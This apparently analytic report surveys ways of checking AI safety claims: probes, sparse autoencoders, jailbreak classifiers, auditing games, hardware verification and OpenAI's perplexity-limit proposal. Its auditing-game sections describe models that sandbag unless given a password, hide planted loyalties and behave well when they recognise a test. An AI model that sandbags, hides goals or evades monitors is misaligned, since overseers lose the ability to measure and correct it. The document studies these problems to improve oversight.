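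A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a more ambitious tool. It is a small neural network that converts the activations *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to reconstruct *h* from *z*. It is trained on unlabelled data to minimise ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*Ω(*z*), where *ĥ* is the reconstruction, Ω penalises using too many entries and *λ* is the weight of that penalty. Researchers hope that each entry will come to stand for a recognisable concept, which would let them read what the model is representing.

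*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with several ordinary methods on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. The researchers fitted each SAE probe to the 16 or 128 SAE entries, out of between 16,000 and a million, that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The SAE probes beat the best ordinary method on 2.2% of the datasets. They also didn't help on average when examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, which were the conditions in which the researchers had expected them to be useful.

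Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) beat ordinary probes on 8.7% of datasets when both could use every token of a text. When the ordinary probes could use only the last token, SAEs won on 19.6%. Some earlier reports of an advantage for SAEs may therefore have come from comparing them with weak baselines.

Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE entry that seemed to stand for living rooms. It scored 0.99 at separating English sentences that contained the phrase "living room" from those that didn't, where guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score dropped to 0.64. The entry had responded to the English words, but a reader who trusted its label would have expected it to work in any language.

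Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025 on a task closer to safety, detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe that used one SAE entry couldn't fit the training examples, and one that used about 20 did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority because of this and other disappointing results.

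With a real model, nobody knows which concepts an SAE should have found, so a poor result could mean that the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial data with known features. Linear probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.

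These comparisons favour probes in one respect, since a probe is trained on labelled examples of exactly what it has to find. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in a discussion of the DeepMind results that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe at sorting texts into two groups. On this view, the experiments used a task where understanding the model helped little. SAEs might still help people find something they hadn't thought to look for. Smith and colleagues used one to discover that their harmful and harmless requests were formatted differently, which a probe could have used to tell them apart. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly discovered that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing more often ended in a full stop, but then found that an ordinary probe revealed this too.

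The literature as a whole is more mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and attributes much of the disagreement to differences in tasks and comparisons. In one benchmark, researchers tried to control which language a model replied in by changing its activations. A simple method of adding the average difference between two sets of activations scored 84.5, while a method using a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

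Probes need examples to train on, which is a serious limitation when the misbehaviour is rare. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on between one and ten examples of spam or dishonest answers. When they added hundreds or thousands of ordinary examples, the five best probes scored about 0.05 higher on average than with equal numbers of both kinds, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The code is public, so others can repeat the experiment. But they warn that spam is a simple concept for a modern model, and that detecting it well doesn't guarantee success with new and complex kinds of misalignment.

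### Probes in commercial products

Anthropic uses a linear probe as the first stage of a safeguard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score is high enough, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the final decision combines both scores.

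In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computing of an earlier design that ran a Haiku-sized classifier on everything. It needs much less computing because the probe reads activations the model has already calculated. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas running even a small language model as a separate checker needs about 8 billion.

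The low-compute stage, a probe, doesn't seem to have weakened the safeguard. On stored attacks, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier and better than a smaller classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Its mistakes also overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller classifier's did, so combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked especially well. Several AI judges of similar design lacked this kind of independence when they graded the same answers.

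Human attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the oldest system. These counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none would be found by chance about 12% of the time. The results better support the conclusion that the final system is at least as strong as the oldest one than the conclusion that it is much stronger.

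Google found that a probe can be too simple. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest one scores every token and averages the scores. It missed 13.7% of short attacks, but 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, some about a million tokens long. A short harmful request hardly changes the average over a long stretch of ordinary code.

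Kramár and colleagues fixed this with a slightly more complex probe that scores ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest score. It missed 3% of the long attacks, even though they had trained it only on short prompts. On a combined measure of misses and false alarms, its error was 2.64%, against 6.18% for the plain probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that costs more than 10,000 times as much to run. Using the language model only for the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

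An outsider who checked the plain probe only on short prompts would have found it somewhat worse than the alternatives, but would not have learned that it was nearly useless on long ones. When another AI model disguised the attacks as stories, the improved probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

Both companies' results support a modest version of the fourth premise. A simple detector can match an elaborate one when its designers know what they are looking for and have examples of it. But outsiders can't necessarily check a detector just because it is simple. People can't use a probe for a closed model without access to the model's activations, so customers can test only whether the whole system stops their requests. For an open-weight model, a student could fit a similar probe and test it.

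### What a test of behaviour can't rule out

The strongest challenge to easy checks concerns claims that something is absent. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that testing a model's behaviour can't show that it has no hidden objective. A model that has one but behaves well whenever it is being tested will produce the same test results as a model that has none.

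Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with such an objective fails the tests half the time, and a model without one always passes, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. But if the model can recognise tests and always behaves well in them, a pass leaves the chance at 10%, and so do a thousand more passes in tests run by independent checkers. Extra checkers would help only if some of them tested the model in a way it didn't recognise.

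Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs think that tests of behaviour are enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, or to measure bias and robustness within stated limits. They object to using such tests as proof that a model isn't deceptive, has no hidden objective or won't escape human control. A safety claim can be true and still be what they call "fragile", which means that an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or that the evidence doesn't support that kind of conclusion.

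They respond to the comparison with aircraft and medical devices by saying that engineers in those fields understand the main ways a product can fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions it will meet. AI developers don't yet have equivalent limits for their most capable models.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access needed to verify compliance with a law or guideline and the access independent evaluators can normally get. They rated 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. The table gives the seven they discuss most fully.

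| Law or guideline | Evidence it generally assumes | Whether outsiders can verify the claims |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, on the most capable general-purpose models | Tests of behaviour and documents | Partly, with special access |
| California's SB-53 | Tests of behaviour and documents | Not with the access evaluators now get |
| Singapore's generative AI framework and AI Verify | Tests of behaviour | Yes for some claims, partly for others |
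| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Tests of behaviour and documents | Partly, with special access |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Tests of behaviour and documents | Partly, with special access |
| Council of Europe AI Convention | Tests of behaviour | Partly, with special access |
| OECD Recommendation on AI (2019) | Tests of behaviour | Partly, with special access |

Singapore does best because AI Verify, its testing toolkit, mostly covers narrow properties that outsiders can measure, such as robustness to specified inputs. In the full list, three entries get the worst rating, 16 get the middle one, Singapore gets a split rating, and a United Nations resolution has no rating.

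The ratings involve considerable judgement. SB-53 and Article 55 have the same entry for evidence but different ratings, so the difference must come from how Seth and Sankarapu read the claims behind each law. SB-53 requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Seth and Sankarapu themselves infer that such a description is meaningful only if developers can establish that hidden objectives are absent. They acknowledge that many laws may deliberately ask for a responsible process rather than proof of a result. They also checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts or official materials.

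Their explanation of why the gap persists is a more direct challenge to the case for easily checked safeguards. They describe an "incentive gradient" in which three pressures favour quick, shallow tests: companies want to release products quickly, countries want to stay competitive, and researchers prefer measurements that are easy to make. Once a law accepts shallow tests as evidence, later laws tend to copy it. For example, in 2024 California's legislature passed SB-1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. The governor vetoed it, and its replacement, SB-53, relies mainly on disclosure.

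A rule favouring whatever outsiders can check easily could add to this pressure. A developer might choose a refusal test over an investigation of hidden objectives because a thousand people can rerun the test, and then present their agreement as evidence of safety in general. Seth and Sankarapu expect the gap to last because of the pattern, but say they have not proved what causes it. Their first recommendation, which requires no new science, is that laws state which claims a behavioural test can and can't support.

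### Searching for planted secrets

Researchers can measure how well deeper inspection works by planting a secret in a model and asking others to find it. Anthropic ran such an auditing game in 2025, asking teams to find a model's hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu report that teams with tools for studying the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. The successful teams had far more access than independent evaluators get under current laws.

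The game is good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence about which kind matters, because the less successful team lacked data as well as tools. Marks later cited the game as a case where a simpler method, semantic search, had proved a good alternative to SAEs. Semantic search looks through text by meaning rather than exact wording. If searching the data is enough to find a planted objective, outsiders would need permission to search it more than they would need rare skills. Developers seldom give that permission, but with it, others could easily repeat the search.

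A later game was much harder for the investigators. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team could detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on tests. One group prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did as well as they could. Some of the models also had odd habits meant to mislead the investigators, such as overusing double negatives.

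A second group spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using linear probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, because it wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real ones. The probes correctly indicated deception in one model, but the odd habits also triggered them. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the group classified two of the five correctly, which is still fewer than coin tosses would get on average.

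Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question worked better than these verdicts suggest, restoring the model's full performance every time. It also improved some honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Someone who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof. An outsider with permission to train the model could repeat this procedure cheaply, though sharing even one correct answer from a test about biological weapons might be dangerous. Taylor and colleagues also caution that sandbagging triggered by a password may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model develops on its own.

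In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a version of this game that others can run. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country, which the models don't admit to when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with tools the researchers give it. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts, so skilful questioning often worked better than examining a model's internals. The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model to deny it.

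AuditBench weakens the idea that finding hidden behaviour always requires deep access. It doesn't refute Seth and Sankarapu, whose argument is about showing that nothing is hidden. Because Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, the agent and the software, anyone can measure how often an investigation method fails on planted behaviour. Taylor and colleagues released their models too. Behaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training may be harder or easier to find than planted behaviour.

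### Making inspection repeatable

If deep inspection could follow a fixed procedure, there would be less of a trade-off between shallow checks that many parties can repeat and deep checks that few can perform. Seth and Sankarapu propose testing such a procedure.

1. The developer makes a specific claim that a model reliably behaves in a certain way in a certain context, such as refusing to give detailed help with making biological weapons.
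2. The developer supplies three kinds of evidence besides the refusal rate: a linear probe that detects relevant requests, an experiment showing which parts of the model cause the refusals, and a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training.
3. An independent body sets minimum standards in advance. The probe, for instance, must score at least 0.95 on new examples.
4. An independent checker reruns the work inside a secure computer that keeps the weights sealed.
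5. The check has a fixed computing budget, such as one day on an H100 graphics chip.
6. The checker publishes the outcome even if the results fail to reproduce.

At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, a day on that chip would cost $72. The main obstacles are therefore access and the security of the machine. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and some smaller experiments are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full experiments on models above about 400 billion are not.

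The proposal is promising, but it doesn't solve the problem that motivated it. Its first step covers only claims that a checker can decide using a set of test examples, which would exclude "This model has no hidden objective". The checker also follows the developer's own code, so the check is a reproduction rather than an independent replication.

The internal evidence can also be misleading. In activation patching, the experiment on causes, researchers replace the activity at one point in a model with activity from a different prompt and see whether the answer changes. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which this changed the answer through a route the model hadn't been using. Another laboratory could repeat the result and reach the same wrong conclusion about how the model works. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection to their plan, and hope that requiring three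 kinds of evidence to agree will make such mistakes less likely.

A good probe score may also be less reassuring than it seems. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one reply in 10,000 were deceptive, a million replies would produce fewer than 100 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Such a probe could help reviewers decide which replies to examine, but an alarm would be weak evidence of deception.

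Another response is to limit what a model can do whatever its objectives, for instance with the provable limits on network access described earlier. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such controls are useful but argue that they address a different question. Proof that a confined model can't send data out doesn't show that it wouldn't try.

### Hardware that rivals can inspect

The case for simplicity is strongest when the two sides expect each other to cheat. Nuclear inspectors may need to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it. They can measure its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about its design. A device called an information barrier can make the measurement, compare it with a known warhead's and show only whether the two match. The owner worries that the device will leak the measurement, and the inspectors worry that someone has rigged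 it to show a match every time.

In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed building a warhead inspection device around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. It has about 3,500 transistors, compared with about 80 billion in an H100, and they are large enough to examine under an ordinary microscope. Also, nobody making the chip in the 1970s had a reason to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. The two sides would still need to confirm that a chip was that old, perhaps by buying many and taking some apart at random.

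The old processor is very slow by modern standards, but the comparison needs little computing. In terms of the model at the start of this section, the inspectors give up hardly any strength and greatly reduce the chance of a hidden flaw. Such a chip could not run a large language model, so for AI the same approach can work only for small parts of a larger system.

One such part is the boundary of a data centre. Naci Cankaya has drafted a scheme for rivals who agree to limit how they use AI but would never trust each other's chips. It relies on optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre-optic cable so that two parties receive the same signal. A splitter contains no electronics, so nobody can hide a program in it.

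The owner of the data centre and the rival inspector each receive a copy of everything that leaves the building. The inspector's computer takes a fingerprint of each output, and the owner checks that only the fingerprints go back to the inspector's headquarters. The inspector later picks some outputs at random, and both sides rerun the model on the original inputs in a sealed room on the site. They confirm that the results match the fingerprints and check that the use was allowed. Only the verdict leaves the room. As with the random reruns described earlier, a few hundred successful checks would be strong evidence that very little of the traffic broke the rules.

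The splitter is simple, but the reruns need exactly repeatable computation, and both sides have to secure the sealed room. The scheme suits running finished models better than training them, because in training thousands of chips constantly exchange data and there may be long stretches without a separate output to check. Cankaya presents it as a proposal that still needs extensive work.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider six ways to verify an agreement, including a related idea: devices that intercept the data passing between AI chips. Some versions could be added to existing chips, but the strongest would require redesigning the hardware around the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around technical measures of this kind until researchers make substantial progress on them. Programmes to protect and reward whistleblowers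 need no new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work. Countries would also have to find any data centres that a rival hadn't declared, because inspectors can't install devices at sites they don't know about.

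## The 2026 proposal to limit AI by a single measure, perplexity

Countries or companies that agree to limit AI must decide what to measure and how to check it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a proposal to use perplexity as the measure, a number that takes one line to define and little computing to calculate. But each developer would calculate it from private code and unreleased models, so outsiders could not tell whether developers were keeping to the limit.

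### What perplexity measures

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. Developers call the result a base model. They then train it further, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Perplexity describes how well the base model predicts text it has not seen before. If the text has *N* tokens, and the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came in position *i*, the pretraining loss is

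*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and the perplexity is *e*^*L*. "Log-perplexity" and "cross-entropy loss" are other names for *L*. Lower values mean better predictions.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30. The loss is their average, 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. The least likely token contributes half of the total loss, which a developer could exploit.

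A model that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving the shortest codes to the most likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, bases its case for measuring perplexity on this link. Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data. On this view, people should follow the advance of AI by following progress in compression.

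The measure also has practical advantages. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that pretraining loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pretraining loss also reflects better training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason.

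### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

OpenAI disclosed the loss scores of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

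These differences look tiny. Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. The new window is centred almost exactly on 50%, or one bit of information per token. The arithmetic doesn't explain why moving from 47% to 50% should bring new abilities. Pachocki is extrapolating from what happened at earlier losses.

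The loss has recently been falling much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one, though the newer rate is based on less than a year of models.

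Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of the proposal. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects current auditing methods to work less well as models improve, and models to become more aware of being tested.

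Perplexity would be the main measure but not necessarily the only one. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Losses are hard to compare across companies, they don't correspond to evaluations that people can act on, they leave out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

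### Why a simple number can be hard to check

Reproducing OpenAI's figure would require the held-out code, the base model and the probability the model assigned to each token. If the test set contained ten million tokens and OpenAI sold access to the base model at GPT-6.2 Astra's input-token price, the check would cost only $80. But OpenAI keeps the code private, and customers get the finished product, whose probabilities later training has altered.

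Outsiders can check a refusal rate more easily than a loss. Someone who doubts a 94% refusal rate can write new harmful requests and try them on the product, but they can't check a loss of 0.76 by writing new code, because only OpenAI can run its base models on that code.

OpenAI has a good reason to keep the code private, since a held-out test loses its value once models have trained on it. But if every company uses its own code, the scores aren't comparable, because one company's codebase may contain much more repetitive, predictable code than another's.

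Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the terms −ln *p* add up to 120 for each. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, and the second model appears to be almost in the window where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token look lower. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion.

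The same problem may affect comparisons within OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the company did not correct for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer method uses 10% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicts the code equally well will have a loss about 11% higher. This could have hidden some real pretraining progress on the graph. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

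OpenAI also concedes that its held-out set is small. A limit of 0.70 requires precise measurement. If the loss varied from file to file with a standard deviation of 0.3, a test on 900 files would have a 95% margin of about ±0.02, the difference between 0.68 and 0.70. Reducing the margin to ±0.005 would take nearly 14,000 files. Comparing two models on the same files is more precise, because code that is hard for one model to predict is usually hard for the other.

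Publishing the figures was still useful. In September 2026, Cotra complained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI were too vague to verify or disprove. A loss of 0.76 on a fixed test is at least precise. The published figures also let METR make its own estimate of the acceleration, although that estimate depends on the accuracy of the numbers OpenAI supplied.

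### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure, called loss an excellent research tool and agreed that it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also published Anthropic's own loss curve. Because each company measures loss on its own code, readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights.

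Kaplan's main objection is that the loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
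| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | as above | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | as above | 140 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and 12 points more than GPT-4.5, which had a clearly lower loss. A limit that blocked GPT-4.5 would have allowed the more capable o3. But the table also gives Pachocki some support. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, and both models predate OpenAI's heavy use of reinforcement learning in its main chat models.

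Mowshowitz observes an even longer example in OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Even if the change in tokens hides some progress, developers in those years taught models to reason at length before answering, and a limit based on pretraining loss would hardly have reflected this advance.

Outsiders can't reproduce the capability index either. According to a page of research notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted a public index and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Kaplan's argument doesn't depend on the exact scores, since anyone who used GPT-4o and o3 could see that o3 was much better at mathematics. But if a company set a limit at 150 on this index, outsiders couldn't reproduce the measurement, just as they couldn't for a limit set at a loss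 of 0.70.

His other two objections concern what developers would do once a limit was in force. They could change the perplexity score by adjusting the training or the test format, without making the model less capable. They would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path. Lorica adds, from the same post, that companies could spend the pause finding better ways to pretrain and might advance very quickly when the limit was lifted.

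Anthropic proposes to track a model's overall capability together with its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It has offered to share data with OpenAI and others. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan's post also raises the possibility of independent testers and evaluators working inside the companies, an idea that neither of OpenAI's two recent essays on limits mentions.

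### An outside test on open-weight models

Kaplan's examples show that ability can rise while loss stays the same, but not how fast this usually happens. On 30 November, Vladimir Ivanov estimated the rate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models that anyone can download. The 19 reasoning models he used were released between January 2025 and July 2026, had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and had base models that were also available.

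Ivanov measured each base model's loss on three collections of text: web pages, code and a miscellaneous set. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and he adjusted the losses so that differences in tokens didn't matter. For ability, he used the finished model's score on the public *Epoch Capabilities Index*, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. He then fitted

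score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

so that *c* estimates how much scores rise each year among models with the same loss. The answer was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so ability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%).

If the same rate held under a limit, models would gain about 14 points in two years instead of 27. Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, but notes that this might still be worthwhile. The result quantifies Kaplan's objection but does not make the proposal useless.

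Ivanov's data also address one criticism of OpenAI's choice of test. Recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code could exaggerate their progress. Losses on the three collections were strongly correlated, and the choice between them hardly changed the result. This eases the concern about code in general, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's particular files are unusual.

Ivanov doubts that the 52% will carry over to the leading closed models. The developers in his sample were free to improve both pretraining and later training. If a limit prevented them from improving pretraining, they would move people and computing to later training, and ability at a fixed loss could rise faster than before. Reinforcement learning may also account for a different share of progress in the best closed models. The sample is small, with nineteen models, and several come from the same companies.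 Restricting the analysis to one company changed the estimate more than most other variations did, although the 52% stayed within the margins of error.

Independent checks like this aren't possible with the closed companies' figures. Ivanov published the code but withheld the scraped text for copyright reasons, so anyone repeating the work must collect similar text or ask him for the original. He also had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro, even though its weights are open, because it didn't fit on the machine he was using.

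### What it would take to check a limit

Companies could make their losses comparable by testing on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. An outside body could collect new text for each test, commit to it beforehand and publish it afterwards. It would have to choose the text carefully, because if one company's model had written much of the new code, that company's next model would probably predict it unusually well.

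The outside body would also need the developer to commit to a particular base model. It would then have to either run that model itself in a secure place or get a proof that the committed model produced the probabilities. A loss test may suit such proofs better than a refusal test, because it involves no random choice of tokens and nobody has to judge the replies.

That would establish the loss of the model the developer submitted. But under a limit, the developer promises that it has no model with a lower loss, and it could break that promise by submitting an older model and keeping a better one private. Checking this requires evidence about all of a company's large training runs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a different kind of limit that would supply some of this evidence. Companies would log all their computing by purpose and reduce the share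 that goes to making models more capable, from 66% to 20% in one example. They argue that basic logging would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. Their measure is much more complicated than perplexity because someone has to classify every kind of work, but they designed it for auditors. Larsen also co-wrote the analysis that rated a perplexity limit as good but weaker than other proposals.

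Shared text and a committed model would address only part of Kaplan's concern about manipulation. A developer could no longer choose an easier or harder test, but could still train the model to score badly. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If the model gave text containing that letter a probability of zero, its perplexity on that text would be infinite. A developer could evade a limit with a less obvious version of this. Giving a probability of two in a billion to tokens that make up 0.5% of the text would add about 0.1 to the model's loss, raising it from 0.68 to 0.78.

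A checker who could see the loss for each token would notice this trick, because a few tokens would account for an eighth of the total loss. Spreading the damage over many kinds of text would be harder to detect. Testing on several types of text would help, but Ivanov found close agreement among them in models whose developers had no reason to manipulate the result.

Kaplan's objections about reinforcement learning would remain even if the measurement were perfect. A reliable check on pretraining might strengthen the incentive to shift effort elsewhere, because companies could no longer cheat on the limit. Regulators could add a limit on the finished model's capabilities, some of which outsiders can already test through the released product. Outsiders would find it much harder to check the other two things Anthropic wants to track. A model that is good at evading monitoring might hide that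 ability during a test, and the companies hold most of the evidence of how much AI speeds up research.

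## A few auditors with deep access or many checkers with little

The evidence of how much AI is speeding up a company's research consists of training records, the scores of unreleased models and what the staff have noticed. Advocates of expert auditing want companies to show this evidence to a few qualified outsiders, who would tell everyone else their conclusions. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and learned a good deal that it could not share.

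### What auditors could see that customers can't

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for giving auditors deep access. They want auditors to verify what leading developers claim and to judge how the companies work, using model internals, training records, accounts of how each company uses its computing power, and staff interviews. Companies in other industries already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and people they hire to break into their networks, so AI companies could do the same under similar contracts.

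Brundage and colleagues mainly argue that testing a released product cannot reveal every danger. A company's own staff may use a model for months before customers see it. A thief could copy the weights and train the refusals away, or a manager could overrule the safety team. A published refusal rate of 94% could be accurate in all of these cases. They therefore want audits of whole companies, covering misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would also compare a company's conduct with its own published safety policy, in what is often called a compliance review.

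They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much a given audit can establish.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice; auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems | Recommended for all developers within about a year of the most capable models |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
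| AAL-3 | Auditors take less on trust and examine a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The last row is an important concession, because a company determined to mislead its auditors might succeed. After reviewing an Anthropic report in 2025, METR similarly acknowledged that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

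Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already evaluate AI systems, so they have an interest in the outcome. But they recommend that audit procedures be automated, transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, and that conclusions lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They disagree with people who favour cheap public checks mainly about evidence that a company can't publish.

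### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company is improving its models and how much of the change is due to AI. The work took about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with staff. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, the labour would have cost about $110,000, enough to pay for more than 4,500 of the $24 refusal tests.

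METR called its access unprecedented, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic provided measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing used for each, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, but it could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it examined Anthropic's records of them rather than testing them itself.

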